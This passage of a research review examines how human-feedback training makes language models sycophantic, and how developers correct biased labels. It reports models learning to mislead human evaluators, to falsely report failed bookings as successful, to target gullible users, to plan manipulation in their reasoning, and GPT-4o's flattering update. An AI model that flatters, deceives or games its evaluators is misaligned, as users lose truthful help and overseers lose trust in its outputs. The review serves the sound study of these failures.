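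The paper allows a margin for real choices that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model differs from them by 2 percentage points on average, a positive gap is still guaranteed when the average log-odds exceed about 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement in about 55.5% of evenly matched pairs. Below that threshold, the gap could be positive or negative.

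This bias is a preference for whatever the prompt expresses, so including prompts from both sides of an issue doesn't remove it. A rater might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because the rater shares the user's misconception and picks the response they believe. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

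### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. Their prompts were factual questions with either a doubtful suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

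Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger for challenges than for suggestions. Larger reward models did no better, with similar shares at about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the ones that leading companies use.

On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward models favored correction, so more optimization should reduce sycophancy there. The researchers next applied best-of-N to a different language model, using the same reward model to pick the responses. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and decreased on the others. Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. But the two steps used responses from different language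 models, so the experiment shows that a gap measured on one model's responses can predict another model's behavior.

The same language model was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after RLHF than before it. This can happen even if only a minority of prompts favor agreement, because a few large increases can outweigh many small decreases.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The two instructions probably changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or assured tone. At least one prompt also has no false belief to correct, since it asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

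### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

penalty = max(0, (1/λ) · ln(m₁/m₀))

The penalty, which the paper calls λ, is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level before training. In the example with rare excellent corrections, it is 0.33 points at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 2, because in the second case training already makes agreement less common. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence. In this sense it is the smallest correction that works, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting policy already had.

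The paper supports the penalty only with theory. The formula gives a separate value for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also describes a single penalty that holds average agreement constant. Either version needs a detector to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. A policy could learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the facts that count against them.

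Penalizing one feature can also push a policy toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. A policy penalized for agreement might similarly shift toward praise or a reassuring tone, if raters reward those too.

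## Have language models learned to exploit raters' weaknesses?

The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the conditions under which training makes a behavior more common, and several studies have looked for such changes in real models. Their results can support three different claims. Suppose, as before, that raters skim the last third of long answers:

- **Drift.** After training, the policy makes more mistakes near the end of long answers, because answers like that kept earning high scores.
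- **Representation.** The model has information about the weakness itself, separate from its information about which answers are right. It could predict, for example, that a hurried reader will approve an answer that a careful one would reject.
- **Deliberate use.** The model leaves the weak part for the end because it expects the reader to miss it there.

Drift requires no information about raters. There is good evidence for drift, some evidence for a limited form of representation, and very little for deliberate use.

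### What raters and voters reward

Public chatbot arenas rank models by people's votes, and style has a large effect on those votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. A ranking model that adjusts for style narrowed the spread in ratings among ten models from 365 points to 208. If that spread is the gap between the best and worst models on the usual Elo scale, the best model's expected win rate against the worst falls from 89% to 77%. List items and bold text had larger weights than length, and headers had no effect.

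Even the adjusted ratings correlated with answer length at 0.72, so the models that wrote longer answers may also have been better in other ways, or the adjustment may have missed part of the style effect. *What Wins a Vote?* used far more data, about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning. It also describes how LMArena, the best-known arena, began adjusting for length and Markdown formatting in 2024. The ranking changed, but the analysis couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Votes like these show what a policy could gain by drifting toward a certain style, but they don't show that any policy has drifted that way.

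Voters and raters also seem to reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

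Agreement is often the right response, but the regression could account for this only roughly, by including truthfulness among its features. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked the claim more carefully by having a language model grade how far each response validated the user and whether the user's own claim deserved validation. The grader matched people's labels on about 92% of test items.

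| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena). The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral and interpersonal questions, where the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. They suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters matter a lot.

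A small margin can still have a large effect after optimization. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more validating response about 59% of the time. A reward model that attributed this whole preference to validation would score the more validating response about 0.35 points higher. Training at λ = 2 would then raise the share of validating responses from 50% to 67%.

A more capable reward model could also learn when raters reward validation. Trained on Community Alignment, it might learn to slightly penalize agreement with invalid moral claims. Trained on Chatbot Arena, it would learn to reward such agreement more than agreement with valid facts. Neither prediction has been tested, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues only audited the labels and didn't train a model on them.

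### What happens when a policy optimizes for approval

Sharma and colleagues first showed that sycophancy was common in AI assistants in 2023. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer, and a user's wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. These models are long obsolete, and the figures don't show that human feedback was the cause.

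To look for the cause of the sycophancy, the researchers optimized responses against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned from both human and AI judgments. With best-of-N sampling, larger values of N made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise a text because the user liked it. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

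The researchers also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. The same network then favored less sycophantic responses. So on at least some questions, it had the information needed to prefer the truthful response but scored the agreeable one higher without the added exchange. I read this as limited evidence for representation, because it concerns the reward model rather than the policy, and because distinguishing truth from agreement requires much less than a model of the raters.

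In another test, the researchers took 266 misconceptions and, for each one, had a language model write 4,096 responses that agreed with the user, then kept the most convincing. The Claude 2 reward model scored these higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

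The researchers then had the reward model choose the best of 4,096 responses from a policy told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model chose a sycophantic one. This shows that the reward model would often prefer sycophantic responses from a capable, sycophantic policy, but not that training would produce such a policy, because the researchers asked for sycophancy.

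Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrate drift under more controlled conditions, using an AI judge in place of human raters. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, some with rubrics that emphasized a value and others with rubrics that emphasized its opposite.

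After 1,000 training steps, the rate of wrongly agreeing with users on test prompts was 39.9% for models trained to emphasize a value, 36.9% for models trained on the opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the two opposing rubrics had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points, and it appeared in all 20 pairs. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the direction of the gap varied.

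### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of drift outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable responses. The model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier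 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Like the new reward signal, the A/B test depended on whether users liked the responses, so a model that had drifted toward pleasing users would be expected to do well on it.

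This is good evidence that drift can happen in a major product, but weaker evidence about how much user ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal. The account also gives no reason to think the model had learned anything about users beyond which responses they tended to like.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar risk with another kind of rating. Its reward model predicts how often users will give a response a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a policy, the predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate. The paper still recommends using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the score alone mainly captures a positive tone.

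### Wrong answers that people approve

Sycophancy is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it. A policy that makes its mistakes harder to find would be a more serious problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark.

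For question answering, the researchers trained the language model against two reward models. One was task-specific and was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, while the other was trained on general votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests.

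People then judged outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the question-answering outputs, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programming outputs, with ten minutes per question and the option to run their own tests. None of them knew which outputs came from before training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

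| Reward used in training | Change in how often people approved | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The abstract gives the main increases as 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people approved wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

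Wen and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training: they used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly more time and ran slightly more tests on programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers instead rewarded the models only for being correct, accuracy rose and wrong approvals increased far less. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

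An obvious objection is that raters had too little time. A passage of about 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so the three-minute limit allowed only a quick search. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. More time might have made the increase smaller, but the study didn't vary the limit.

The programming reward is also open to question because it ignores everything except two easy tests, which is an extreme version of the evaluators' weakness. A reward model trained on the evaluators' verdicts would probably also have learned from the harder errors that some of them caught. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (0.63) and better than actual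 correctness correlated with the verdicts (0.49).

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a bigger problem in the code for the question-answering task. The reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right, and the policy received only the beginning. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages insufficient to determine the answer. Training could therefore reward little except arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

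They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward model.

In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking in this setup entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs complicates this. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as it had in the original setup. By their definition, which requires accuracy to fall as the reward rises, this run showed no reward hacking even without the text, so the newer model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. Their definition is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim, which only requires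 people to approve more outputs without a matching improvement in accuracy.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. They still describe the behavior as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

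I think the question-answering result is still informative, but the critique changes what it means. The reward couldn't reflect quality at all, as in the earlier worked example where raters chose on tone alone. The result shows that real people who had the passage can be fooled by arguments optimized this way. It doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect, and the 72% suggests that a policy will learn to answer correctly when it has the necessary information and correct answers are rewarded.

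The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problems were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

The study supports drift. Wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict those tests. But the same result could occur without such prediction, since a program that passes two simple tests will tend to pass other simple tests.

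### Behavior that depends on the user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit a weakness that only some users had. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training covered four settings: conversations about personal problems, bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

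When all users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had been through safety training. In the booking setting, it learned to report success after a booking had failed, because the users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Only a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans, and their background descriptions implied that they were easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating other users appropriately. The result didn't depend on the descriptions saying that these users were gullible.

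The formula for the best policy under the standard objective helps explain why so few users are enough. (Williams and colleagues used a different training method, but the same reasoning should apply.) Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan earns 1 point more than good advice from 2% of users and 1 point less from everybody else, and that the policy starts out doing each half of the time. At λ = 2:

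| | Harmful encouragement, the 2% | Harmful encouragement, everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that can't tell users apart | 13% | 13% |
| Policy that can tell them apart | 88% | 12% |

The more capable policy is slightly better for most users and much worse for a few. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't include the size of the exploitable group. In practice, size still matters because the model needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

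This kind of behavior is also hard to see in average scores. Training with exploitable users often had no effect on the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting, the trained model switched from lying about bookings to trying to talk users out of booking at all.

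These results suggest that the model represented users in a limited sense, because it used information about them to determine which response would earn approval. But it may have learned only that certain descriptions go with certain rewards, without representing that these people were vulnerable. The main limitation is that no real people took part, so the study can't show how often real ratings would teach this behavior. The researchers also found the behavior in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

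Paid raters should be harder to target because the model being trained usually gets no information about who they are. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversations themselves, as raters did for HH-RLHF.

For more recent models, the best evidence comes from another part of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. They gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

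The models also agreed inappropriately on 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. This mirrors the preference data, where raters favored validation more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The models may have learned this from feedback or from ordinary human conversation, where people are often careful with somebody who doesn't want to be corrected. The study compared finished models, so it can't separate the two. It also used invented users, and developers have since released stronger models than any of the 14.

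### Do models exploit raters deliberately?

In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano warned that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*) and that they already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The studies above contain only a little evidence on whether models do this deliberately to win approval. The adversary that steered people's choices in simple games doesn't help answer that question, because its designers gave it that goal.

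The most direct evidence is the reasoning that models wrote before replying to users in a study by Williams and colleagues. The researchers examined a model trained with users of whom 10% were exploitable, and compared its reasoning about two copies of the same user, one described as vulnerable and one not. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Quite often it included a plan to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit, and in rare cases it openly stated a harmful aim.

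Some of this written reasoning, taken literally, shows deliberate manipulation, but such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from it. Training had rewarded only the replies, so the model may have learned the behavior first and then produced reasoning to match. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. They give examples but don't count how often each kind of reasoning occurred.

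Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to try to detect when the coding model's programs were wrong. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its input. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the coding model, which was trained with ordinary RLHF methods. The model may have had no internal record of which of its programs were wrong, in which case it couldn't have been hiding the errors on purpose, or it may have had one that this probe couldn't read.

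## Which corrections work after the labels have been collected?

A policy can benefit from a rating error only if the reward model has learned that error. Developers with a flawed dataset can therefore try to correct for its errors while training the reward model, which is much cheaper than hiring new raters. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. Those that assume errors are random work well when they are, but can worsen a bias that the raters share.

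### The same error rate everywhere

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded choice has the same known probability ε of being the reverse of what the rater really preferred. They replace the usual loss with:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(recorded choice) − ε · loss(reversed choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

The average of this loss over the random reversals equals the loss on correct labels. But training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, or about 6 times as much at an error rate of 30% and 25 times as much at 40%. Label smoothing, an older method, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident but leaves a bias in the loss.

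The correction works when errors are random. The researchers randomly reversed 40% of the comparisons and trained policies to write positive movie reviews. With direct preference optimization, the corrected loss gave an average score of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The ordinary loss gave 0.88 and label smoothing gave 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

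The corrected loss strengthens errors that come from a shared bias. Random reversals pull every majority toward 50%, so the loss undoes them by pushing majorities away from 50%, which is the wrong direction if a bias created the majority. If a share s of raters picks an answer, the model fits (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε) instead of s, where ε is the assumed rate of random reversals. In the Linda problem, 80% of raters pick the wrong answer. With ε set to 10%, the model fits 87.5%, and the wrong answer's lead grows from 1.4 to 1.9 in log-odds.

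Some methods estimate a separate error rate for each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One gives each rater their own probability of answering in reverse. The other multiplies the reward gap by a trust weight, which is negative for a rater who systematically answers in reverse. Developers can use these methods to identify a few malicious raters and reverse their answers. But changing the sign of every trust weight and every reward together leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to assume that most raters are right. That assumption fails when most raters share a bias.

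These estimates also need many labels per rater. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored far lower, mainly because they had labeled too few items for a stable estimate.

### Error rates that depend on the item

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the error rate vary from pair to pair. A small model is trained to predict the rate from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and the difference between their rewards. If the predicted rate exceeds 50%, training favors the response the rater rejected, so this method can overturn a majority.

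To test it, they took UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labeled by a language model, and reversed labels according to a rule based on features of the pair. The correction could use only length. The table shows how often a small language model then ranked new, correctly labeled pairs the right way round:

| Training method | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
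| Fixed error rate (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Error rate predicted for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the fixed-rate correction did worse than no correction and slightly worse than guessing.

Xu and colleagues' method still can't represent some simple biases, because all of its features stay the same when the two responses swap places. It can learn that raters make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that they favor the longer response.

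A deeper problem, identified by Armstrong and Mindermann, is that the same choices fit different preferences. If raters choose the confident answer 80% of the time, they may prefer it 80% of the time and never err, or they may prefer it only 10% of the time and have 87.5% of their choices reversed. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy learns the right preferences if the error model is accurate, and that the error model converges quickly if the policy is already accurate. They don't prove that both will become accurate if both start out inaccurate.

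One correction is to fit a model of the labeling errors early in training, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize errors. This helped a lot in tests, but it seems risky when the errors follow a simple rule. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, the student models learned those errors quickly.

Methods that discard suspect labels can also do worse when errors depend on what is being labelled. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on simulated robots learning to move. RIME is a leading method that filters out or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model's current predictions. When 10% of the labels were wrong, errors tied to features of the clips led to worse performance than uniform errors in 83% of comparisons.

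The results were more mixed at higher error rates. With 40% of labels wrong, a walking robot did about three times as well when the errors fell on similar clips as when they fell at random, probably because confusing two similar clips does little harm. RIME also often did worse than methods with no step for removing errors. On one task, it was not the best method in 94% of cases. Scores varied a lot between the five runs of each experiment, so the individual differences are uncertain.

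Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the labels of similar items. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here it matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, and the cost of a match is:

cost = distance in meaning between the two items + mismatch between label and prediction

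The method matches only a set share of the data. A label that contradicts the predictions for similar items is a poor match, so the method tends to leave it out. The best share to match was close to one minus the error rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

One study reversed labels in three datasets and tested reward models against the original labels. Its correction method did slightly better than 14 others and much better than ordinary training. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the share of variation that the reward model explained rose from 8.7% to 30.8%. Policies trained with the corrected reward models also scored somewhat higher on safety tests.

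Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool to estimate how many labels are wrong in public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer and 39.0% in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is probably too high. The number of items suggests that they split each comparison into a separate "good" and "bad" response, but a response that lost to an excellent one may still be good.

The paper acknowledges that the method could fail if errors look as systematic as correct labels. It describes this as an adversarial scenario, but it can happen without an adversary. If raters approve eight of ten similar responses that are all confident and wrong, the two labels that disagree with their neighbors are the correct ones, and the method would tend to drop them. Filtering for agreement between raters concentrates shared errors in the same way.

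### Pooling raters who want different things

The corrections above assume one true preference underneath the errors. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study ratings that depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a momentary lapse.

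They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. This is harmless if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, because the ranking then matches the ranking by average value. It can go wrong when groups of raters have different tastes. Suppose raters compare three responses to the same question:

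| Response | Rank for 60% of raters | Rank for 40% of raters | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Long | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Very long | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

A 60% majority prefers the short response to the long one. But the long response always beats the very long one, which gives the long response the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the long response about 0.3 points above the short one. If a policy starts by writing each of the three responses a third of the time, training at λ = 2 makes 63% of its responses long and 34% short.

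If the developer had left out the very long response, the short one would have scored higher. So the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences, because the short response would win if the 60% claimed to like the very long response better than the long one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

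P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A large σ suggests that something hidden affects how raters judge the response. The developer can inspect such responses, or can avoid responses that some raters would strongly dislike by scoring every response by a low percentile of its distribution.

A test of this method used HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. Hidden context accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both kinds of label, compared with 11% for the helpfulness labels alone and 23% for the harmlessness labels alone. So the method detected that the dataset mixed two goals.

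The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response:

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, scored by its mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
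| Normal distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible distribution, scored by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution gave slightly worse results until the researchers used it cautiously. They tested only reward models, so the table doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

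This remedy is useful when raters disagree, but it can't reveal a bias they share. If all the raters pick the confident wrong answer, the model can give that answer a high mean and a small standard deviation, so even its low-percentile score is high. Scoring by a low percentile also penalizes any response that divides raters, including a correct answer that many of them don't want to hear. Because the labels are anonymous, a large standard deviation could reflect either conflicting values or careless rating.

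### Lowering β for suspect labels

Developers can also vary how much they trust the rater from label to label. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely each label is expected to match the rater's real values. Horter and colleagues say the approach estimates difficulty, either with a model or from signals such as clicks and time spent. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, reward models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

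In the earlier example with tone, half of the items were too hard for raters to judge, and a reward model that used the same weights for every item gave quality and tone a weight of 0.84 each. If it were trained without the hard items, it would learn a weight of 2 for quality and 1 for tone. That is a large improvement, but the model would still reward a confident tone, because tone also sways raters on items they can judge.

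Horter and colleagues look at the rater's answer as well as the question. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the recorded choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each label:

β = logistic(k · (θ − D))

The threshold θ determines how suspect a label can be before it loses influence, and k determines how sharply the influence falls. In the larger of the two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The formula therefore works almost like a switch. The sharp drop matters because a moderately low β can increase the wrong answer's lead, as it does in the Linda problem.

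Varying β between labels can correct a bias that a fixed β cannot. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer leads by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Any other fixed β changes the size of the lead but not which answer is ahead. If the three biased labels instead get a β of 0.05 and the sound one gets 0.95, the sound answer leads by about 2.5 points.

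The experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of cognitive bias, each with one sound and one biased answer. The researchers trained reward models and then policies, both based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and measured how often the policy gave the sound answer:

| Biased labels per sound label | Fixed β = 1 | β adjusted for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
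| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Mistral gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training, so training with adjusted β improved it even when most labels were biased. Other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as a β of 1. Training with adjusted β had no clear effect on scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

In a second experiment with 205 questions, 9.4% of answers were sound when the judge assessed only whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, no better than with a fixed β. When the judge assessed only the response, 54.6% were sound. Horter and colleagues conclude that the judge has to look at the response. The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods like that of Singhal and colleagues, because every question in the dataset was designed to trigger a bias, so there were no easy questions from which the reward model could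 learn better weights.

No human raters took part in either experiment. The researchers decided which answer counted as biased and marked it as preferred in a fixed share of the labels. Real raters' mistakes may be less clear-cut and harder for a judge to spot.

The method also needs some correct answers. The judge systematically got the direction wrong on some kinds of bias, so the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each kind to decide when to reverse its scores. They also chose k and θ using a validation set with known answers. A developer could collect this many labels for known biases, but not for a bias that nobody has identified.

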